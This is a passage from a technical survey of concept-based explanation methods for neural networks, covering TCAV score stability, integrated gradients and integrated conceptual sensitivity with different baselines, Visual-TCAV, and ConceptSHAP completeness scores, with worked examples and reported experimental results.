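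The class scores became less variable with larger budgets for every method, including the ordinary sign count, though their variability generally fell more slowly than 1/N. This is further evidence that extra pictures make TCAV scores more stable with the difference of means. The ordinary score was the most variable of the four at every budget, and the α\* version was the least variable. The α\* version's squared error on class scores stayed close to that of multi-run TCAV, as the theory predicts. The α† version had the best Brier score when the reference direction pooled all species, while the α\* version generally did better when the reference direction gave each species equal weight.

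This experiment evaluates each method against another CAV, so the results show how well each method predicts what more data would give. They are not evidence about whether the networks use the attributes.

### One CAV or several?

Wenkmann and Garreau advise several runs of modest size, whereas Schnoor and colleagues advise using all the reference pictures for one CAV and smoothing the votes. They differ partly because Wenkmann and Garreau aim to minimize the variance of the ordinary, sign-based score for a fixed number of reference pictures. Low variance alone is a poor aim, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have zero variance. Schnoor and colleagues either compare variances at the same mean, which leads to α\*, or require a vote that can be read as a probability, which leads to α†.

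For difference-of-means CAVs, the evidence favours the smoothed score. The theorem shows that α\* does at least as well as multi-run TCAV when the theorem's assumptions hold. Results on bird images suggest that it still does when the covariance is only an estimate, but they come from one image collection, tested by the method's inventors. The case for the smoothed score is weaker for SVMs and logistic regression, because their covariance has no simple formula and the analyst may need repeated runs to estimate it. Repeated runs also reveal unstable scores without assuming a normal distribution.

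Both sides assume a fixed number of pictures, but reference pictures are usually easy to get. An analyst can give every run a large reference set, and the only drawback is more computing time. Concept pictures are scarce. Splitting 50 of them into five batches, as in the model of Schnoor and colleagues, leaves ten for each CAV, while reusing all 50 in every run doesn't show how much the result depends on them. The standard error τᵢ includes the concept pictures' contribution without any splitting, which is perhaps the best practical reason to compute it.

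The choice of score matters little for ranking concepts. On the bird images, α\* ranked them almost exactly as multi-run TCAV did, and α† almost exactly as the ordinary score did. The choice matters more when a concept's score is near 0.5, and the individual standardised sensitivities tᵢ are then more useful than any average of them. If most of the tᵢ lie between −2 and 2, the analyst needs more example pictures. If half are above 2 and half below −2, more pictures will not help, because the concept has opposite effects on different inputs.

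## Attributing a single prediction with integrated gradients

Conceptual sensitivity is the slope of the output at one point, so even a perfectly stable value does not show how much a concept contributed to a prediction. The output can be flat at that point even if the concept raised it a lot.

Suppose a network outputs the probability σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the strength of a concept. As z rises from 0 to 6, the output rises by 0.4975, from 0.5 to 0.9975. But the derivative at z = 6 is only 0.0025, about a hundredth of the derivative at z = 0. An analyst who treated the derivative as the concept's contribution would conclude that the concept hardly mattered at z = 6, where it is strongest.

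Using the logit avoids this problem here, because the logit is z itself. But a network can also level off before the logit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at x = 0.

### Adding up the slopes

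Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by averaging the slopes between the input x and a baseline x′, such as a black image. The integrated gradient of entry i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + r(x − x′)) dr,

where ∂ᵢf is the slope of f with respect to entry i, and r runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first factor is how far the entry moves, and the second is its average slope along the straight line between the two points. In the example with σ(z), this gives 6 × 0.0829 = 0.4975, the whole rise in the output.

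With several entries, f changes along the line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂ᵢf. Integrating both sides from r = 0 to r = 1 gives

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

This property, called completeness, means that the attributions add up exactly to the change in output. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions still add up to the change.

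They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave sets of axioms that do uniquely identify it. The analyst still has to choose the baseline.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

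Integrated gradients divides the change among pixels or activations, not among concepts. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues therefore apply the idea at a hidden layer and project it onto a CAV. If a′ is the baseline's activation, the integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + r(a − a′)) · v dr.

The first factor is how far the activation has moved along the concept direction, and the second is the average conceptual sensitivity along that path. Here h is the class probability rather than the logit. The score for a whole class is the average ICS over the inputs rather than a count of signs.

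Because v appears twice, reversing it leaves the ICS unchanged. A positive ICS for stripes can mean either that the picture has more stripes than the baseline and stripes raise the probability, or that it has fewer stripes and stripes lower the probability. The analyst has to look at the two factors separately to tell which.

ICS does not satisfy completeness, because CAVs can overlap and rarely cover the whole activation space. For example, if h(a) = a₁ + a₂, the output rises by 2 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The ICS is 1 along the direction (1, 0) and 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 along (0.6, 0.8). The total of 2.96 is too large because the two directions overlap. If we replace (1, 0) with (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), its ICS is 0.04 and the total is exactly 2. The scores sum to the change in output for any full set of perpendicular directions, but an analyst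 who picks concepts by name will almost never have such a set.

Some analysts replace the gradient in TCAV with integrated gradients and still count signs. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (Obadic, Levering and colleagues, 2024) does this with a black-image baseline, for networks that predict household income in Paris and the liveability of Dutch cities from aerial photographs. But the dot product of the integrated gradients with v is not the ICS, and it can have the wrong sign. Suppose a concept lowers an activation by 1 from its baseline value, and this raises the output by 1. The integrated gradient is 1 and the CAV's entry is −1, so the dot product is −1, whereas the ICS is 1.

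### Four baselines

*Best of both worlds* compares several baselines, of which these are the most important:

- **Black image.** a′ is the activation that a black image produces.
- **Maximum entropy.** a′ is an activation close to a at which the network is undecided, with a probability of 0.5 if there are two classes.
- **Concept-forgetting.** a′ = a − λv, where the analyst chooses λ.
- **Concept-occluding.** a′ is the nearest point on the boundary between the concept and reference sets. This is the concept-forgetting baseline with λ equal to the activation's distance from the boundary.

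With the concept-forgetting baseline, a − a′ = λv. Since v has length one, (a − a′) · v = λ, and therefore

ICS = ∫₀¹ λ∇h(a − λv + rλv) · v dr = ∫₀¹ (d/dr) h(a − λv + rλv) dr = h(a) − h(a − λv).

The ICS is then a finite difference, the drop in output when we subtract λv from the activation. It needs two forward passes and no gradients. If we divide it by λ and let λ shrink to zero, we get the conceptual sensitivity.

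The baseline can change the result enormously. Let h(a) = σ(a₁ + a₂), a = (4, 2) and v = (1, 0), and let the CAV's boundary be at a₁ = 1. The conceptual sensitivity is 0.0025, as before, and the ICS is:

| Baseline | Baseline activation | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Black image (if its activation is zero) | (0, 0) | 0.33 |
| Maximum entropy | (1, −1) | 0.25 |
| Concept-forgetting, λ = 1 | (3, 2) | 0.004 |
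| Concept-forgetting, λ = 10 | (−6, 2) | 0.98 |
| Concept-occluding (λ = 3) | (1, 2) | 0.045 |

The first two baselines also change a₂, so the path crosses the steep part of the curve, and the concept gets a share of the whole rise from 0.5. The concept-occluding baseline leaves a₂ at 2, which keeps the output at 0.95 without the concept. This baseline suits an analyst who wants to know what would happen without the concept, while the black image suits one who wants to divide up the whole prediction.

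The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts the same amount, λ, from every input, even one that does not show the concept. The team points out that a small λ makes every score small, and a large one makes every direction look relevant. The concept-occluding baseline adapts λ to the input, but λ is negative for an image on the reference side of the boundary, so subtracting it adds some of the concept.

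A blank picture may not be neutral either. In *Best of both worlds*, a network that tells vertical bars from horizontal ones gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white image 100%. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the choice of baseline as more important than the attribution algorithm. For its language model, Steerling, the baseline is the symbol that stands for a hidden word, which has a meaning the model learned in training.

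### Coloured bars

That bar network is the clearest case of TCAV overestimating a concept's importance. The team trained it on noisy 100-by-100-pixel images of red or green bars, with colour independent of orientation. It classified every test image correctly. Changing a bar's colour shifted the output by only 0.0011 on average, so the network barely used colour.

All three layers nevertheless encoded colour perfectly, and its TCAV score was significant in two of them. The sensitivities to colour were positive in the first two layers and negative in the third. They were smaller than the sensitivities to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs and ignores their size. With a black image as the baseline, the ICS was close to 0 for colour. For orientation, it was about 0.5 in images of vertical bars and about −0.5 in images of horizontal bars.

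To compare methods across networks, the team used the model contrast score, which is a concept's score in a network that needs the concept minus its highest score for any class in a network that does not. The calculation uses only correctly classified images. For TCAV, the ideal contrast is 0.5, because the concept should score 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. For ICS, a larger contrast is better.

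On the bars, with a second network trained to recognise colour, the median TCAV contrast was 0, 0.93 or 1 for every concept and layer. The score of an irrelevant concept jumped between 0 and 1 from one CAV to the next. The median ICS contrasts were between 0.33 and 0.56 with the black-image baseline.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

The team repeated the comparison on BAM, a collection from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Each picture shows one of ten objects, such as a dog, pasted onto one of ten scenes, such as a bedroom. The combinations are balanced, so neither predicts the other. One network learned to recognise the objects (80% accuracy) and another the scenes (91%). These are the ranges of the median contrasts for three objects and three scenes in ResNet50, with λ = 100 for the concept-forgetting baseline:

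| Layer | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting | ICS, black image | ICS, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth convolutional stack | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fifth convolutional stack | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Last layer | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

Near the output, ICS with the concept-forgetting baseline separates needed concepts from irrelevant ones well. In the fourth stack, it separates them for scenes but hardly for objects, and with the other two baselines the contrast almost disappears. TCAV's medians in that stack are close to the ideal of 0.5, although they vary a lot between CAVs.

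The test is somewhat unfair to TCAV because it evaluates each CAV separately. Close to the output, only the average score over many CAVs is likely to be near 0.5 for an irrelevant concept. But averaging would not have corrected TCAV's result on the coloured bars, where colour was significant over many CAVs.

ICS has the opposite weakness, since it shrinks when the CAV is inaccurate. If only a linear layer and σ follow, the ICS with the maximum-entropy baseline is

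ICS = cos²(v, w) × (h(a) − 0.5),

where w holds the linear layer's weights. For a concept that truly lies along w, an error of 45 degrees in the CAV halves the score, and an error of 60 degrees leaves a quarter of it. On the bars, cutting the number of training pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 reduced the contrast from 0.45 to 0.15. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the training pictures improved the results for most layers on BAM. A low ICS can therefore mean that the network doesn't use the concept or that the analyst has a poor CAV.

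### Zebras and basketball

The team computed ICS for 100 ordinary photographs of zebras in the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, with a white image as the baseline. Stripes scored high, as they do with TCAV. Zigzags and dots had TCAV scores of 0.0002 and 0.18, which would suggest that they count against "zebra", but their ICS did not differ from that of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. In three hand-picked pictures, the score for stripes rose and the score for "horse" fell as the zebra filled more of the frame.

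For "basketball", the concepts ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had a TCAV score of 1, so TCAV could not rank them. ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. Race and gender had TCAV scores of 0.91 and 0.85, but their ICS was again no different from chance. The team warns that this does not prove the network unbiased. The race CAV classified only 75% of pictures correctly, compared with about 99% for the four basketball concepts, and an inaccurate CAV would lower the ICS even if the network relied on race.

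### The user study

The team also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an Inception network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". One group saw no explanations, another saw class-wide ICS scores, and the third group saw both the class-wide scores and the scores for each picture.

| Explanations | People | Accuracy | Accuracy on the network's 11 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
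| None | 27 | 69% | 68% |
| Class-wide | 28 | 65% | 68% |
| Class-wide and per picture | 23 | 82% | 74% |

The scores for each picture clearly helped, while the class-wide scores did not and may have hurt slightly. People in the third group also agreed with one another more often about what the network would predict.

But the ICS of a picture depends on the network's output for that picture, so the scores partly reveal the output. In the formula with cos², for example, the ICS is positive exactly when the network favours the class. The study therefore shows that people can use ICS scores to guess an output, but not that they understand why the network produced it. The gain was also small for the network's errors, where an explanation would be most useful. Some participants wondered whether low scores for every concept meant "not zebra" or just that the analyst had left out the concept that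 mattered.

### Visual-TCAV

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add a map of where the network recognises the concept. Their method is for convolutional networks, whose layers produce a stack of grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position. It works as follows:

1. Compute a difference-of-means CAV and average it over positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
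2. Multiply each channel of the picture's activation by its weight, add up the channels and set negative values to zero. Rescale the resulting map to between 0 and 1, using typical values from the reference and concept sets.
3. Compute the integrated gradients of the class logit, with an activation of all zeros as the baseline, and keep only the positive ones. Rescale them so that their total is the rise in this logit divided by the largest rise of any class.
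4. Weight each channel's attributions by its positive CAV weight, multiply by the map and add everything up.

In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

Visual-TCAV uses the CAV to select channels rather than as a direction to move in, and it can't produce a negative score, so the result is not an ICS. De Santis and colleagues also warn against adding up the scores of several concepts, since the same activations may count toward both "wheel" and "car".

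The Visual-TCAV paper tested the method on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, some with a coloured letter tag. It trained five networks, each with tags on a different share of the training pictures (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then measured their accuracy on pictures with the wrong tag. The more a network relied on tags, the further its accuracy fell. Visual-TCAV's scores for zebras, taxis and tags mostly followed this pattern, whereas TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags in every network that had seen tags.

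The network trained only on tagged pictures had learned to classify any picture without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag a score near zero. But because it keeps only positive evidence, it could not show that the network relied on the absence of the other two tags.

The choice of baseline mattered much less here than for ICS on BAM. Replacing the zero baseline with an average activation or random noise changed the scores by about 0.01 to 0.03 on average and barely changed the ranking of pictures for a given concept. The rescaling in the third step may partly explain this. Using 20 integration steps instead of 300 also made almost no difference.

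De Santis and colleagues then checked the scores by removing the concept. At each position in the last layer, they gradually subtracted the part of the activation along the concept direction that exceeded the average for reference pictures. They tested 49 pairs of a concept and a class, with 200 pictures each. In ResNet50V2, the average logit during the removal was 14.2 for the concepts that Visual-TCAV ranked first in their class, 18.4 for those ranked second and 18.9 for those ranked third. Removal also gave the same order as Visual-TCAV in VGG16, and mostly the same order in InceptionV3. This is a modest test because each class had only two or three concepts, but it is evidence that the ranking reflects what the network uses.

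Elisha and colleagues build on Visual-TCAV but remove part of the picture instead of a direction. They black out the region where a concept's map is above average and weight the concept by the relative drop in the class probability. This also removes everything else in that region, so blacking out a stripe on a zebra's leg removes part of the leg too. To decide which activations matter, they replace integrated gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules. The change made little difference on a test that reveals pixels in order of importance, where their method scored 59.2 with relevance propagation and 59.0 with a relative of integrated gradients.

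### Integrating over concept strengths

Another way to deal with overlapping concepts is to write the activation as a sum of concept directions, a ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, and integrate over the strengths cᵢ. The attribution of concept i is cᵢ times its average conceptual sensitivity as all the strengths rise together from zero. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 1) has strengths of 0.25 and 1.25. The attributions are 0.25 and 1.75, which add up to 2 as they should, whereas the ICS values added up to 2.96.

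*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses this approach to compare what different networks rely on, and *Guided by Stars* (2025) applies integrated gradients to concept activations in a time-series classifier. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the difference between two class scores, such as "zebra" minus "horse", so a concept that raises both equally, perhaps "four legs", gets no credit. In these methods, completeness holds only for the part of the activation that the concepts reproduce.

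*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists integrated gradients alongside the simpler option of leaving out one concept at a time. Three outputs with two concepts, each at strength 1, show how the results compare:

| Output | Integrated gradients, each concept | Drop after removing one concept |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ + c₂ | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, c₁ + c₂) | 0.5 | 0 |
| c₁ × c₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

If the rest of the network is linear, integrated gradients and removing one concept at a time give the same scores. If either concept is enough to produce the output on its own, removing one has no effect, but integrated gradients gives half the credit to each. If the output needs both concepts, removing either one eliminates it, so the two drops add up to twice the output.

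Integration is therefore unnecessary at a layer followed only by a linear one, where multiplying the strength by the gradient gives the same result. *ConSim* (2025) uses this product, citing a proof that it is optimal there. At earlier layers, the result depends on the path as well as the baseline. Some researchers interpolate the network's input and use the resulting activations as the path, while others take a straight line between two activations, as ICS does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) warns that the methods used on internal activations are not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms that justified integrated gradients for inputs.

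*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) uses a stricter criterion than removal. It looks for a set of units that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other units take, and that loses this guarantee if any unit is dropped. It uses integrated gradients only to show the chosen units on the picture. The method needs a linear final layer and activations with known limits, which most modern networks lack, and its "concepts" are single units that may not match any human idea.

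Steerling avoids the estimation because it is built so that every logit is an exact sum of contributions, which a user can read off as the model runs. This option is not available for a network already trained in the usual way.

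## Dividing credit among concepts with Shapley values

Removing one concept at a time gives no credit to concepts that can replace each other. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this by adding the concepts one by one in every possible order and averaging what each contributes when it is added. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses it to divide a network's accuracy among a set of concepts.

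### The Shapley value

Suppose m players earn something together, and let u(S) be what a group S would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the size of the group. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the share of all m! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

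The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, a result that *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) traces to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to what all the players earn together, minus what an empty group earns.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- **Dummy.** A player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
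- **Additivity.** If the earnings are the sum of two games, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two games.

When both concepts have strength 1, the Shapley value gives the same results as integrated gradients for the outputs c₁ + c₂, min(1, c₁ + c₂) and c₁ × c₂. For c₁² × c₂, however, integrated gradients gives the first concept ⅔ and the second ⅓, while the Shapley value gives each ½.

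The axioms leave open what u should measure, and this choice determines what the values mean.

### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues measure the worth of a set of concepts by how accurate the network can be when its later layers receive only the information in those concepts. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Cut the network at a layer, as for TCAV. The layer may produce a separate activation for each part of the input. In the VGG16 image network, for example, the fifth convolutional layer gives 49 activations of 512 numbers, each covering a square of 164 by 164 pixels.
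2. Scale each activation to length one and take its dot product with each concept vector. Set values below a threshold to zero, then scale the resulting list for each part to length one. These are the concept scores, s(x).
3. Train a map g that turns the concept scores back into activations, while keeping the rest of the network, h, fixed. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer network with 500 hidden units for g.
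4. Feed g(s(x)) into h, and measure how often the predicted class matches the true label.
5. Compare this accuracy with that of the original network, f, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both.

If y is the true label and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

η = [sup_g P(y = argmax h(g(s(x)))) − a_r] / [P(y = argmax f(x)) − a_r].

Here P is the share of validation examples that satisfy the condition, argmax picks the class with the highest probability, and sup_g means that g is the best possible map. If a network with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate, and g recovers 70% accuracy, then η = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. (The completeness property of integrated gradients is unrelated.)

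The concept vectors can be CAVs fitted to labelled examples. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* suggests computing the completeness score after a TCAV analysis and labelling more concepts if it is too low. TCAV alone can't reveal that the set of concepts is incomplete, since ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of the network's accuracy unexplained.

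### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value with the completeness score η in place of u. It computes the concept scores from concept directions but takes no derivative. Its original form gives each concept one number for the whole model.

A concept's ConceptSHAP value doesn't measure whether the concept raises or lowers a class score. A concept that reliably marks pictures as "not a zebra" helps g recover the right label just as much as one that marks them as zebras. With the best possible g, adding a concept can't reduce completeness, because g doesn't have to use it. No concept should therefore have a negative ConceptSHAP value.

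ConceptSHAP can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of m independent concepts, each present in half of the inputs, and a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present. With only m − 1 of the concepts, no map can do better than guessing, so η = 0. With all m, η = 1, and by symmetry each concept gets a score of 1/m.

TCAV can miss these concepts. For m = 2, we can write the output as a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂, whose derivative along the first concept is 1 − 2a₂. The output is 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the derivatives are 1 and −1. The first concept's TCAV score for this class is therefore 0.5, which looks neutral, although ConceptSHAP gives the concept half of the credit.

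For a single class j, Yeh and colleagues replace η with

η_j = [P_j(j = argmax h(ĝ(s(x)))) − a_{r,j}] / [P(y = argmax f(x)) − a_r],

where P_j counts only examples whose true label is j, a_{r,j} is the accuracy of random guessing on those examples, and ĝ is the map they have already trained on all classes. Averaging the per-class values, weighted by class size, gives back the overall ConceptSHAP value. The zebra version measures how many zebra pictures the reconstructed network labels correctly, but it doesn't count the horses that it mislabels as zebras. It also pools all the zebra pictures, so it can't explain one prediction.

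Calculating the Shapley values exactly requires the completeness of all 2^m subsets, and the best map must be found separately for each subset. Yeh and colleagues therefore use KernelSHAP, which evaluates some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts a subset's completeness from the concepts it contains. The regression coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

### Duplicate concepts

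Suppose concepts A and B carry the same information, perhaps because the analyst has listed both "striped" and "stripy", and C carries different information. The completeness score is 0.6 for A alone, B alone or both together; 0.3 for C alone; and 0.9 for C with A, B or both.

In every order, whichever of A and B comes first adds 0.6, and the other adds nothing. A comes before B in half of the orders, so A and B each get 0.3. C always adds 0.3.

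| Concept | Completeness alone | Drop after removing it | ConceptSHAP | ConceptSHAP if B is not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | – |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three concepts get the same value, though A alone is worth twice as much as C. With a third copy of A, each copy would get 0.2 and C would rank first. This follows from the axioms, since symmetry requires equal values for the copies and efficiency fixes their total. But if an analyst uses the values to rank ideas, the ranking will depend on how many synonyms are on the list.

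Yeh and colleagues removed one of any two concept vectors whose dot product exceeded 0.95, which reduced 70 concepts to 53 in their animal experiment. This filter can miss duplicates when the vectors are CAVs, because two methods can fit CAVs to the same pictures and get vectors whose dot product is below 0.95. Listing the completeness of each concept on its own beside its ConceptSHAP value, as in the table, is a simple way to spot a concept that has lost credit to a near-copy.

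### The original experiments

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues trained the concept vectors together with g to make completeness high, rather than starting from labelled concepts. They added terms to the training objective that keep the vectors different from one another and close to the image patches or phrases that best match them.

Yeh and colleagues first tested whether their discovery method recovers known concepts. Their artificial images contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, and the labels depended on only five of the shapes. Twenty graduate students looked at the ten patches closest to each discovered vector and named the shape the patches had in common. Each method produced five vectors and was judged by eight students. The students identified all five relevant shapes from the vectors of Yeh and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component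 analysis, 3.8 for k-means clustering and 3.0 for ACE. This is good evidence for the discovery method, at least on simple images, but the students did not judge the Shapley values.

The animal experiment used an Inception V3 network with 90% accuracy on 50 kinds of animal. One of the 53 concepts was grass texture, which had a high per-class value for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another was oval heads with large round eyes, which was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. These results are plausible, but the experiment has no known answer to compare them with.

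The most informative experiment used a network that labelled film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 90% accuracy. Four concepts, each matching phrases of ten words, had a completeness of 0.97. To check the concepts, the team added five phrases close to one concept to the end of every test review. Before this, the network's average score was 0.516, where higher means more favourable.

| Concept (typical words) | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases | Change |
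|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 ("not", "too", "even") | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 ("like", "love", "character") | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 ("excellent", "wonderful") | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The concepts rank differently by ConceptSHAP value than by effect on the score. Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP value, but phrases from concept 1 changed the score almost three times as much. Concept 4 has the lowest value and the second-largest effect. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 cannot explain. A concept gets a high ConceptSHAP value for helping to recover labels that the other concepts miss, even if its effect on the output is weaker than theirs.

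The four values also add up to 0.901 rather than 0.97. The two numbers should be equal if the empty set has a completeness of zero, as the paper's version of the efficiency axiom assumes. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) computed ConceptSHAP for language models, using TCAV's concept vectors. They had an AI model write texts from a known causal model, so they could change one concept, regenerate the text and measure the effect on a prediction. In each of the two cases where they list the top concepts, only one of ConceptSHAP's top three was among the three with the largest effects. If there were eight concepts, a random list would match 1.1 on average. A method that compares similar texts matched two in one case and all three in the other. Two short lists are weak evidence, but they don't support reading ConceptSHAP values as effects.

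### Information that the network does not use

The map g can learn to recover information that is only correlated with a concept. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and half of the pictures show zebras. The network predicts "zebra" when a₁ is positive, and its predictions are always correct. It ignores a₂, which has the same sign as a₁ in 95% of pictures.

From the concept direction (0, 1), g can recover the sign of a₂ and set a₁ to a matching value. The reconstructed network is then 95% accurate, so the completeness is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the analyst also includes the direction (1, 0), the ConceptSHAP values are 0.55 for a₁ and 0.45 for a₂. Yet the network's output does not depend on a₂, so the derivative along (0, 1) is zero everywhere. Completeness therefore measures what a set of concepts encodes about the label, whether or not the network uses it.

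Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, prove a general result for one concept that is either present or absent and a network with two classes. They replace the true label with the network's own prediction, on the grounds that whether a borrower repaid a loan is irrelevant to why a model approved it. Write the concept as c and the prediction as h, each equal to 1 or −1. The best recovered accuracy is then

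½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| × P(c = ℓ),

where ℓ takes the values 1 and −1, and E[h | c = ℓ] is the average prediction among inputs with that value of the concept.

The formula holds because g can only assign one prediction to inputs with the concept and one to inputs without it, and the best prediction for each group is the more common one. In the zebra example, the average prediction is 0.9 in one group and −0.9 in the other, which gives ½ + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95, as before. The formula contains no gradients, weights or activations, so any two models that make the same predictions get the same score.

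Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of pictures, all of which the network labels "zebra", and the network also labels 60% of the other pictures "zebra". The more common prediction is "zebra" in both groups, so the recovered accuracy is 64%, the same as if g always answered "zebra". The concept raises the chance of that prediction from 60% to 100% but adds nothing to completeness. If the analyst sets a_r to 0.5, completeness is still 0.28 with or without the concept, because always giving the more common answer beats random guessing.

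Feng and colleagues interpret completeness as measuring whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, and TCAV as measuring whether it is necessary. Being a Persian cat, for example, is sufficient but not necessary for being in the cat family. The completeness formula supports their interpretation if "sufficient" means that the concept predicts the output. Interpreting TCAV as a measure of necessity requires much stronger assumptions. Their theorem covers the mean sensitivity at the last layer rather than the sign count, and it applies only if the network assigns an input to the class when the input's activation points almost exactly along the class's weights. For the two measures to agree within 0.1, the angle between the activation and the weights must be below about 3 degrees.

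The analyst has to train g, and the training can go wrong. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) tested this at the last layer of a ResNet-50 that recognises about a hundred kinds of object. It used one concept direction per class and measured how often the reconstructed network predicted the same class as the original.

| Concept directions | Agreement with a learned map | Agreement without one |
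|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own weights | 9.0% | 100% |
| Random | 97.6% | 1.3% |

The classifier's own weights contain everything the last layer needs, so a linear map could have recovered the predictions exactly, and the 9% must be due to poor training. The random directions have no meaning, but together they retain enough information for the map to identify the class. The map recovered only the top class, not the logits, which were wrong by 168 on average. A high completeness score therefore isn't evidence that the concepts are meaningful, and a low one may only mean that g needs better training. An analyst can guard against both errors by also computing the score for random directions and for the classifier's weights.

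Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure that doesn't need a learned map. It adds up the concept scores, weighted by their importance, and compares the result with the network's output for every class. With five concepts per class, ConceptSHAP reproduced the top class for only 6.3% of pictures, while the best method reached 99.7%. The test is harsh on ConceptSHAP because its values are shares of an accuracy, which Yeh and colleagues did not design as weights in a sum. But the result does show that a reader can't combine the values to work out what the network will predict.

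Because the completeness formula uses true labels, concepts can predict the labels better than the network does. *GCExplainer* (2021), a method for networks that classify graphs or their nodes, compares completeness scores with model accuracy. The completeness score was higher than the accuracy in four of seven datasets, and the largest gap was 0.967 against 0.899. Feng and colleagues replace the labels with the network's predictions, which avoids rewarding concepts for correcting the network's mistakes.

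The learned map is unnecessary when only a linear layer follows. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) defines completeness as the fraction of that layer's weight vector that the concepts account for. In the zebra example, the weight vector points along a₁, so the concept for a₂ correctly gets zero. The map is also unnecessary for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then computes its answer from them. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports Shapley importances of concepts for each node of such a model.

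### Missing concepts and many concepts

A concept's value is an average over subsets of the list, so adding or removing one concept can change the values of all the others. In the example with an odd number of concepts, leaving out the last one reduces every other value from 1/m to zero. In the zebra example, leaving out a₁ doubles the value of the unused a₂, from 0.45 to 0.9. By contrast, a TCAV score with random reference pictures does not depend on which other concepts the analyst tests.

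If the overall completeness score is 0.4, the list misses most of what the network's accuracy depends on. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the list includes what the network uses, because in the zebra example the unused concept alone reaches 0.9.

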